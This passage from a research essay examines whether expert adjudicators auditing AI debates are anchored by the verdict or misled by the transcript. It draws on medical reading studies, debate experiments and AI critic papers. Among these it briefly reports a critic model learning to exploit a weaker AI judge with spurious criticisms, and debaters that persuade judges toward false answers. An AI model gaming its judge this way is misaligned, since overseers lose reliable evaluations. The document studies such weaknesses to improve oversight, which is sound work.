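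Some of that 0.44 would have appeared even if the experts had ignored the AI system, because its estimate and an expert's fresh estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. Elmore's trial avoids this problem because it randomised which cases came with a diagnosis.

Averaging can also be sensible, because two independent estimates are usually better than one. Without time pressure, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had help. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Across 560 judgments, the experts followed the AI system from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times and from the correct side to the wrong side 38 times. Those 38 changes are 7% of all the judgments and a somewhat larger share of those that started on the correct side, but without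 a control group we can't tell how many would have changed anyway.

A pathologist who wants the best estimate for a patient has good reason to give weight to a second opinion. But an adjudicator who gave weight to the verdict being audited would ruin the audit, because the auditor needs an answer that doesn't depend on that verdict.

How much weight an answer receives also depends on who gave it. In Scotland's breast screening service, two readers examine each mammogram, and the second can look up the first reader's opinion and identity. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves, and less with those who were less experienced. If the two had worked independently, the order in which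 they read should not have affected how often they agreed. The researchers couldn't see which second readers had looked up the first opinion, and they found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected.

Physicians seem to defer to an AI system no less than to a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

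Blind verification is a safeguard in which a second fingerprint examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first concluded. The FBI didn't use it in 2004, when it matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The examiners who checked the match knew about the original identification, and they confirmed it. Spanish police then matched the print to another man. One case can't show how often knowing the first conclusion misleads examiners, but it does show that several experienced people can endorse the same mistake one after another.

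### The price of blinding

Breast screening also provides the largest comparisons of blinded and non-blinded experts. In the south of the Netherlands, pairs of radiologists read 87,487 screening mammograms between 2009 and 2011. The programme alternated by month between telling the second radiologist the first one's decision and withholding it. If either radiologist suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. Two years of follow-up showed that screening had caught 83% of the cancers under blinded reading and 76% under non-blinded reading.

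The blinded readers also raised more false alarms. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more women called back. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader's alarm changed nothing if the first reader had already raised one, so the extra recalls must have come from women the first reader had cleared. Second readers were more likely to disagree with an all-clear they hadn't seen, and most of the extra recalls this produced were wrong.

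Adding a second blinded reader to a single reader has much the same effect. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screens, the second radiologist found 82 cancers that the first had missed and added 530 false positives.

At English screening centres, a third reader or a small group instead reviews disagreements before anyone calls the woman back. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,119,191 screens at 43 of these centres, about a third of them with a blinded second reader. Blinding was associated with fewer recalls (3.96% of women, compared with 4.16%) and no clear change in the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues think that non-blinded second readers go along with some of the first reader's false alarms, which then never reach the third reader.

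Their data support the first part of this. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if she knew and 69.8% if she didn't. The fall in recalls is less certain, because the centres were not randomised. First readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, and they can't have been reacting to a second opinion that didn't exist yet. (The pattern did hold within the six centres that used both procedures.)

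In England, knowing that the first reader had cleared a woman did not influence the second reader, but in the Netherlands it apparently did. English second readers recalled about 2.3% of the women the first reader had cleared, whether or not they knew the first reader's verdict, although knowing that the first reader had raised an alarm did influence them. The two countries may differ because an English reader's doubts only sent the case to a colleague for review, while a Dutch reader's doubts sent the woman for tests. If so, adjudicators may be readier to contradict a verdict when they know that somebody will check the disagreement.

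### Wrong suggestions from AI systems

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

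Two years later, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* described a smaller test in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's markings. In half of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table gives the share of mammograms put in the correct category and the share of wrongly marked brain scans rated as unremarkable.

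| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the brain scan study, it seems to have removed the effect, although that result is based on 30 ratings. In the mammogram study, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

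The mammography figures probably exaggerate how much a wrong suggestion misleads people. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions may have raised the readers' scores above what they would have achieved alone. Sánchez adds that the readings had no real consequences and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But a lower error rate could also make each error more misleading, because people who rarely meet errors may trust the system more. They may then miss a larger share of the errors that do occur, just as Epping and colleagues' participants were more likely to miss cancerous cells when those cells were rare.

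Trials with language models have produced more varied results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

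Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, compared 28 physicians at four levels of experience, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients from their admission records, answered again after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and answered a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's list did not include the correct diagnosis, physicians often did not improve, and some did worse.

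Specialists probably gained little because they had less to learn from the list. This suggests that anchoring may be less of a concern with experts, but also that exposure may do less to reduce their errors. With only seven physicians at each level, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Experts sometimes pay too little attention to an AI system's answer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had to question the model themselves, so some may never have obtained its best answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which researchers tried to train a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's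 help from notes by those who didn't. The classifier performed at about chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, although the classifier could have missed an occasional wrong diagnosis that a physician had picked up from the chatbot.

### Experts who label text

Most AI debates will be about written material, so a small study of how policy experts label text is relevant. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, choosing from a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. Agreement between expert and model, adjusted for chance, averaged 43.9% when the experts worked unaided and 71.5% when they were shown GPT-4's labels.

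The size of the change varied greatly between experts. One expert's agreement with the model rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Each comparison is between two different interviews, so some of the difference may come from the texts. But every interview appeared in both conditions, with different experts, and agreement was always higher when the experts were shown the labels.

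Schroeder and colleagues had found a similar jump among crowdworkers and wondered whether specialists would react differently. On the whole, these four experts did not, though here too some of the changes may have been improvements. They also worked through 225 words a minute with the labels, compared with 96 without them. At that speed, they seem unlikely to have considered all 20 topics for each paragraph.

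An earlier stage of the study, in which the experts drew up the list of topics, shows more directly how suggestions can narrow a search. The two experts who worked unaided produced 27 topics between them. The two who started from GPT-4's list produced 12, mostly by merging and deleting its suggestions. All four then met to agree on a final list, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. An adjudicator who sees the debaters' answers first could likewise miss the correct answer if neither debater proposed it.

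### From diagnoses to debates

In nearly all of these experiments, the expert saw one answer from one source. Most debates present two opposed answers, so without a verdict the expert has no single answer to drift toward. The medical evidence therefore mainly supports hiding the verdict and gives much less reason to hide the candidate answers. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, warned in The Hospitalist that a first report may contain critical information that the second doctor needs. That supports showing an expert the debaters' reasoning, which can influence her in ways that a bare answer can't, but a verdict without reasons contains no such information.

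Debates over a single proposed solution are more of a problem, because the expert can't avoid learning what the AI system thought was correct. She would probably defer little to the debate's judge, who knows less than she does, but the evidence from the Scottish readers suggests that she would give more weight to the answer of an AI system that usually outperforms her. The auditor can still hide from her whether the critic objected.

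Anchoring should also be weaker on questions with checkable answers than on those that call for judgment, such as whether a plan is too risky. The physicist with the rolling cans can work out the energies, and if her result contradicts the verdict, she has a solid reason to trust her result. A pathologist who doubts her reading of a slide can look at it again, but she can't settle the matter with a calculation. Adjudicators who have hours for each question should also do better than experts who are rushed. When Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown, the AI system misled them no more often, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

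None of these experiments gives a figure that an auditor could use to correct her results, but she can measure how far seeing a verdict moves her own experts toward it by copying Elmore's design. She would show the experts the verdict for a random half of the debates and withhold it for the rest. If they disagree with 22% of the hidden verdicts and 17.6% of the visible ones, seeing the verdict has removed a fifth of the disagreements. She doesn't need debates with known answers, because the two halves should contain about the same share of failures. The sample must be large, though, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size with 200 debates in each half.

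## Does reading a debate move people toward the truth or toward the better-argued side?

Lay people who read a debate between two AI systems end up closer to the truth on average, mainly because the second debater keeps them from abandoning correct answers. But this average doesn't settle the question for an audit, which depends on how readers do in the debates the judge got wrong.

### What an opponent changes

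Unlike a lone adviser, a debater can't rely on leaving out what hurts its case, because the other side gains by pointing out the omission. Someone who reads the debate also learns that there is a case against the answer, which a fluent explanation from one adviser can hide.

However, the two debaters still choose what the reader thinks about. If the first debater in the rolling-cans example had replied only to the point about friction and never mentioned that the ice has to spin, the reader might have thought only about friction. A blind expert, by contrast, would probably have started with the energies.

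Early experiments gave mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates tested in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with debaters who could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this approach with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues made the speakers more persuasive, for instance by picking the most convincing of several draft speeches. This made verdicts more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

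In that setting, persuasive skill helped judges reach the truth as long as someone argued the other side. But the judges couldn't read the story, and they had a tool that showed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Much of the benefit must have come from facts the judges could get only from the debate. An adjudicator can usually look up whatever the debaters can. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on questions with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat answering directly.

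### Which answers people give up

Carro and colleagues' experiments come closer to an audit, because neither the readers nor the debaters had a special source to draw on. In the main experiment, 92 people chose which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short speeches, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI advocate that had been told to defend either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

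The debate result is weaker than it looks, because these readers started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing alone would have improved their score. With only 92 readers, 57.6% is not clearly above 50%. But Carro and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all three experiments, 324 readers went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a score that guessing would rarely produce.

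*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The AI debaters could cite scientific sources, and participants could question them. A session took about 11 minutes. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

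The last two columns of the table are the misleading rate and the correction rate, which follow from the published figures.

| Experiment | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate (main experiment) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Carro, debate (all three) | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |
| Carro, single advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
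| Rahman, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman, single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |

In both studies, a debate corrected about as many wrong answers as a single adviser did, or slightly fewer. But people who heard only one side gave up 31% to 44% of their right answers, compared with about 15% for those who also heard an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a write-up of experiments on code, logic and mathematics, reports a similar result for AI judges, with full single-adviser sessions leading to much more false agreement than debates did.

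These comparisons somewhat favor debate, because the single adviser defended the false answer half the time and a real AI system would usually be right more often. Its mistakes would still be dangerous, though. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who had been right gave in 51% of the time when the adviser argued for a false answer. The misleading rate for debates is also less certain than the table suggests. In Carro and colleagues' three experiments it was 11%, 11% and 26%, although readers saw the same kind of debate each time.

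Debates helped people with opposing prior beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' main group, people who began with a false general belief (for example, that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft) went from 20% to 44% on the specific question, while those with a true general belief went from 62% to 70%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical participants each gained about seven points from debates. With the single adviser, the sceptics gained five points, but the mainstream group lost more than seven.

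Rahman and colleagues' participants were harder to correct when they felt sure of their answers, but apparently no harder to mislead. Debates corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence. Participants lost 12%, 20% and 13% of their right answers at the same three confidence levels.

People's confidence after reading is a more useful signal. In two of Carro and colleagues' experiments combined, 61% of answers after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the answers. An auditor could therefore give extra weight to confident answers from experts who have read the debate, but about a quarter of these lay readers' most confident answers were still wrong.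 Confidence also rises whether or not people have learned anything. Among readers who heard a single advocate, average confidence rose from 57 to 73. They became more confident than those who read a debate, but were right less than half the time.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

An opponent can challenge a false claim more easily than undo the effect of a style. In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, both sides laid out facts, then both argued, then both replied. The participants had not read the story. The rewritten arguments and replies used one of four techniques: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, or anchoring, which here means relying heavily on information the reader had seen early on. There were 68 debates, based on four stories with several versions of each.

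Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four techniques, taken alone, moved verdicts by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant, because fewer people saw each one. The study supports the claim that rhetoric sways readers, but it doesn't show which kind auditors should worry about most.

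Only 30% of the participants who saw a rewritten debate could say which side was using the rhetorical trick. These 88 people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people who had already rejected one side may have been readier to call it biased. The difference may therefore not mean that adjudicators should learn to spot rhetorical tricks.

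Speaking order seems to have mattered more than any of the techniques. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so the side that spoke first won about 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong. But there were only four stories, and within each story the same side always went first, so the first speakers may have had the stronger cases.

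An auditor can guard against an order effect by reversing the order of the two sides for half of the experts. Carro and colleagues could do this easily because their debaters wrote each round simultaneously. Reversing the order doesn't work when each speech answers the one before.

The detective debates were difficult for reasons that had little to do with rhetoric. Liu and colleagues paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most. Overall, participants were right only about half the time. An adjudicator who could read the whole story would presumably do much better and be harder to sway.

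### More accurate overall, less accurate on the failures

If reading a debate misleads people 15% of the time, that is an average over all debates, including many in which the false side argued badly and persuaded hardly anyone. The judge's mistakes will tend to come from the debates in which the false side argued well.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 debates. In 850 of them the true side argues better, and the judge gets 25 wrong. In the other 150 the false side argues better, and the judge gets 75 wrong. Experts who answer without reading the debate get 15% of the questions wrong in both groups. Experts who read it first get 5% wrong where the true side argued better and 45% wrong where the false side did. Reading first lowers their overall error rate from 15% to 11%, so it would look better in a trial that measured average accuracy. But experts who read first miss 35 of the judge's 100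 errors, while those who don't miss 15.

The numbers above are invented, but Rahman and colleagues published figures that can be used to estimate how strongly two readers' errors overlap. They had GPT-4o judge the same claims that people had judged, in the same debate format. The people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 58% of the claims, but they agreed on 67.9%. This implies that the people were wrong on roughly 46% of the claims that GPT-4o got wrong and 23% of those it got right.

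If GPT-4o had been the judge in an audit and these people the adjudicators, a_F would have been twice a_C. Part of that gap must come from difficult claims that both would have got wrong even without a debate. The published figures don't include how often people agreed with GPT-4o before they read anything, so we can't tell how much the debates added to the gap. An auditor could find out by having experts answer one set of questions with known answers without seeing the debates, and a similar set after reading the transcripts, then comparing how often they repeat the judge's mistakes on each set.

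### Experts with time and tools

Most of the people in these experiments knew little about the subject and spent only minutes on each question. Carro and colleagues also barred their readers from looking anything up. An adjudicator has more knowledge, more time and better tools, but because she knows more, she also starts with more right answers that a debate could lead her to abandon.

Whether reading helps her overall depends on her blind error rate, e, the correction rate, c, and the misleading rate, m. Reading corrects a share e × c of all her answers and spoils a share (1 − e) × m. She therefore becomes more accurate only if

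e > m/(m + c)

The threshold is 31% using the rates from Carro and colleagues' three experiments, and 25% using Rahman and colleagues' rates. An expert who errs on 15% of questions without reading the debate would be below both thresholds. If debates affected her as they affected these readers, her error rate would rise to between 21% and 23%.

Experts are probably harder to mislead than Carro and colleagues' readers, who began at about 50% accuracy. Many of those readers' right answers were therefore lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But an expert would have to be much harder to mislead to benefit from reading debates. If debates corrected 40% of her wrong answers, her accuracy would improve only if she lost fewer than 7% of her right ones.

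Reading a debate can make AI judges more or less accurate, even when they already answer most questions correctly. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading the same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this holds for people, experts who know more than the debaters have little to gain from reading the debate, while those who know less may gain a lot.

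The largest test of how arguments affect experts comes from radiology, though no one argued the opposing side. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

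Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their own figures give only partial support. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw the ranked list gave its wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. But those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it when it was wrong only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not make errors easier to reject than no reasoning at all. (Some radiologists in every group would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone.)

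The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the arguments very closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they adopted it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the text. That would be good news for an audit, but it would also mean the reasoning helped less than the headline result suggests. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients on whom all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

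Seeing the reasoning helped radiologists even with patients in their own subspecialty, where they did 13 points better than radiologists without help. By contrast, specialists gained little in the haematology study by Yu and colleagues, but both studies had small groups.

Time and tools may help less than one would hope. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first saw an answer from GPT-4 with an argument for it, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

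After this research, the group without the list got 74% of the answers right, and the group with it got 73%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done as well by accepting all of them. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, probably because they searched for support for an answer they had already seen. A surgeon would know which sources to trust and which claims to doubt, so she should get more out of 20 minutes than they did. But the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who has read the transcript will undo its influence just because she can look things up.

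Seeing both sides first may reduce this problem. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 lay people discussed questions with an AI model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both moved less toward the answer the model favoured. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. This is encouraging for audits, because experts most need to resist the model when it is wrong. However, the experiment had no separate judge, so it can't show whether reading both sides protects people when the judge has read the same arguments and chosen wrongly.

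How an expert uses the arguments probably matters as much as how long she has. The code and logic version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises anyone who relies on debate to find out whether the judge treats a critic's claim as something to verify or as testimony. An auditor can find this out about her experts by having them record which claims they checked and how. In Liu and colleagues' study, 242 participants explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things such as motive or opportunity. Some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others, so the gap doesn't prove that telling people to look for it would help. An auditor could test this on debates with known answers by giving half of her experts that instruction.

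## Which mistakes does reading the transcript help an expert avoid?

An expert can learn most safely from a transcript when it contains something she can check herself, such as a calculation, a source or a test case. If she has to trust a debater's claim that she can't check, she may replace a right answer with a wrong one. So whether reading helps her depends partly on the kind of mistake she would have made alone.

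### Mistakes that a transcript can reveal

Calculation slips are the easiest mistakes to correct. Suppose a patient who weighs 80 kg needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute, from a solution of 2 milligrams per millilitre. The pump should deliver 12 millilitres an hour. A pharmacist who works without reading the debate forgets to convert minutes to hours and gets 0.2, which is also one debater's answer. The other debater's working would have shown her the missing step, and she could have redone the sum in seconds. She could have caught most other slips from the candidate answers alone, because a result of 1.2 or 120 matches neither of them. So the transcript mainly helps with slips common enough that a debater has made them too.

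An expert who misreads the question can do everything else correctly and never notice the mistake, but a debate between two debaters who read it differently makes the problem obvious. Elasky and colleagues used debates in this way to clean up BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. One task was to chart several products' monthly sales, with shading to show variation. One debater shaded a single band around the average of all the products, and the other a band for each product. The tests were written for a band per product, although the task didn't specify this. AI models that read the transcripts flagged problems in 646 of the tasks, most often ambiguous wording. The count is rough, but the models also found nine out of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly.

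Even carefully vetted questions can be unreliable. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with marked errors, started from 198 difficult science questions and set aside seven because its experts disagreed with the question writers.

Mistakes caused by missing facts are harder to avoid. A tax adviser may not know that a deduction expired last year. If a debater cites the amendment that ended it, she can look it up and find out whether it exists. A true but incomplete claim is more dangerous than an invented one. The deduction may still be available to people who claimed it before, including this taxpayer. The opposing debater has an incentive to mention this exception, but can do so only if it has that information.

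Reading probably helps most with overlooked cases, because a case can be very hard to find and very quick to check. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, a program gave the right output for every input from 1 upwards but printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. A blind reviewer could try a dozen ordinary inputs and pass it. The critic named the zero case, which anyone could have confirmed by running the program once. (The judge, an AI model, ignored the objection and credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't contain.)

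Debaters also overlook things, especially missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. Seven errors are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a transcript will more often reveal a false statement in an answer than an omission.

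### Right verdicts for bad reasons

An expert who answers blind can't see how the judge reached the verdict. Suppose the judge in the rolling-cans debate picks the water because "liquids run downhill faster". The blind physicist also answers "water", so the auditor correctly records a right verdict, and the bad reasoning doesn't affect the measured failure rate. But a judge who is right by luck may well fail on the next set of questions.

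Elasky and colleagues found this problem in trial debates about mathematics. In one, the AI that proposed the solution asserted without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic accepted this. The final number was correct, so the debate would have passed a check against an answer key. They also had Claude Opus review how their AI judges reasoned about code. For the weakest judge, it labelled between 30% and 75% of the correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. No person checked those labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

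An auditor can test for lucky rejections with solutions whose faulty step is known. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts wrote flawed solutions with one clear first error, subtle enough to fool a non-expert. A judge who rejects such a solution but blames the wrong step has not understood it. Somebody has to read the transcripts and the judge's explanations to study the reasoning in real debates, but it doesn't have to be the experts whose answers the auditor uses to estimate f.

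### Do critiques help people find flaws?

In 2022, before capable AI debaters existed, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI model's criticisms help people find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they asked people to criticise summaries of long texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the summary's writer had planted to mislead readers. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they could also see the model's criticisms. The researchers had told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, so careful experts would presumably have found more flaws unaided.

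People were almost as accurate with help as without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged that 73% of the criticisms made without help were valid, compared with 71% of those made with help. But people with help made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to find mistakes in code. They compared it with contractors who typically had five years' experience of the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. The AI critic caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers attributed the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. Overlooked cases and missing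 facts therefore seem common even among skilled people with time and tools.

Contractors who started from the critic's review wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than the critic did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also looked at answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor agreed and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This gap exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers. Some contractors may also have believed a false objection.

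Newer AI critics can find real problems that experts miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review. But the AI reviewers were also wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, usually because they didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over several files or exaggerated minor issues. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Two debaters built from similar models may likewise overlook the same flaw.

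Some false objections are easy to dismiss. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of papers, and some of them wrote confident, detailed criticisms of figures they had never seen. A reader who has the paper can check these criticisms by looking at the figures. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared how well people and AI models find design faults in software. It found that 17% to 18% of the faults the models reported were false, compared with 0% to 14% of those the human inspectors reported. Many of the false reports described misaligned labels or wrong colours, which anyone could check on the screen.

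Critics trained against a judge may learn to make objections that are harder to dismiss. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment on mathematics by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit a weaker AI judge with spurious criticisms.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. The raters then saw an AI system's scores and comments, some good and some bad, and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, the researcher who set the correct scores had read the system's comments first, which probably made the system and anyone who followed it look more accurate. The system's scores were off by an average of 0.55 points against the researcher's scores, but by 0.85 against the raters' blind consensus.

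Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the AI system's scores with false ones, at least two points away from the originals. Given one false score and one sound one, picking the score the raters agreed with less would identify the false one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters caught some of the errors but missed many that they could have confirmed by watching the video.

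### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

An average accuracy score doesn't show whether a critique helps people reject wrong answers or accept right ones. Elasky and colleagues measured how often five AI judges accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones. The judges assessed a stronger model's solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles after seeing only the answer, after reading a defence of it, and after a debate with a critic. The table gives each error as a share of all the solutions judged.

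| Judge and task | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, defence | Wrong accepted, debate | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, defence | Right rejected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
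| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debates with one-sided defences. In that comparison, the critic considerably helped the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen judges, which accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

For an audit, the more useful comparison is with the answer-only condition, because a blind expert in this kind of debate sees the proposed answer but no arguments. In that comparison, only Gemini and the larger Qwen judge accepted fewer wrong answers after reading a debate. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted about 35 more out of nearly 1,000. Claude accepted 22 wrong answers after reading the debates and 19 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Its total error rate still fell from 37% to 19%, but only because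 it rejected fewer right answers. Reading can evidently make a judge more accurate overall without making it better at spotting wrong answers.

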